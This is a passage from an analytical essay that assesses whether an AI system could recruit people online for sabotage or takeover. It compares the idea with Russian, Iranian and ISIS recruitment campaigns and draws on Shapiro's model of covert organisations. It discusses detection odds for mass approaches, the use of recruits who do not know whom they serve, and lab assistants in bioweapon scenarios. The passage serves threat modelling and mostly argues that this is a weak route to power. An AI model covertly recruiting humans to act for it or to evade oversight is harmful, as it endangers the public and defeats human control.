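Approaching many people is a stronger reply when any one success is enough. If only one person in a hundred would carry out a task, a hundred approaches would still give a 63 percent chance of at least one success. But if each approach had a 10 percent chance of being reported, a hundred would almost certainly produce several reports. That rate may be too high, since many people probably ignore such messages without telling anyone. Even if only one approach in a hundred were reported, though, there would be a 63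 percent chance of at least one report.

Iran lost dozens of recruits in its campaign in Israel but still got many small jobs done. An AI system that someone ran for harassment could work the same way, and its human sponsor might not care how many accounts it lost. This method would be too risky for an AI system that had to keep its existence secret.

### No case came close to catastrophe

The deadliest attack reportedly directed online, at Crocus City Hall, killed more than 130 people, and the attackers probably had help from existing networks. Most of the paid recruits in Europe damaged property. Shapiro's work offers one explanation for why covert groups rarely cause greater harm. Social Science Space's *Book Review* (2015) summarises his view that the difficulties of operating in secret normally prevent attacks on the scale of 9/11. He calls the organisation behind that attack "the exception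 that proves the rule", because al-Qaeda could then operate in Afghanistan with a security that terrorist groups no longer have. An AI system that relied on recruits would face the same difficulties and would have no similarly safe place to train them.

The gap is larger still if the concern is an AI takeover. One commenter on the MIRI thread proposed measuring this as control of about a quarter of the world's economic output, roughly equivalent to employing one person in four. ICCT and GLOBSEC identified 172 people whom Russia's services used in Europe over four years. Even if the true number is many times higher, recruiting saboteurs one by one is not a plausible route to power on that scale.

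AI safety writers who take these scenarios seriously mostly do not propose such a route. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that a superintelligent system might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biological laboratory. If that is right, the small number of recruits in the human cases is not an objection to these scenarios. But the argument then depends almost entirely on what the system could design, and sabotage cases cannot test that.

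The cases do bear on the assistants, but people with access to a biological laboratory are unlike most of the recruits in Europe. They generally have more to lose, often have colleagues who would notice unexplained work, and are better able to ask what a mixture is for. But outside laboratories routinely do legitimate jobs for customers they have never met, so a false explanation might seem more ordinary there than an offer of cash for arson. The records of ISIS and Russia contain no clear example of a stranger persuaded online to do skilled scientific work, so it is hard to say which consideration would matter more.

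### Recruits who do not know whom they serve

An AI system might not need recruits to trust an AI, because they may not know they are working for one. According to ICCT and GLOBSEC, about four in ten of Russia's identified recruits did not know who was really coordinating them. Someone who thinks he is working for a gang, an insurance fraudster or an ordinary company has no reason to care whether his handler is human. Of all the features of the known cases, this ignorance would probably carry over best to an AI handler, because it depends only on what the recruit believes.

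In Shapiro's model, the leader can choose how much to tell the operative, and an unwitting recruit is the extreme case, told almost nothing about the purpose. He cannot give the sponsor away, but he also cannot adapt when something unexpected happens, because he does not know what would count as success. He may deliver a parcel to the wrong entrance, or a day late, without realising that it matters.

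Unwitting recruits are therefore best suited to jobs that the sponsor can fully specify in advance and check with a photograph. Taking pictures of a building or handing in a parcel at a counter fits this description, but most attacks do not.
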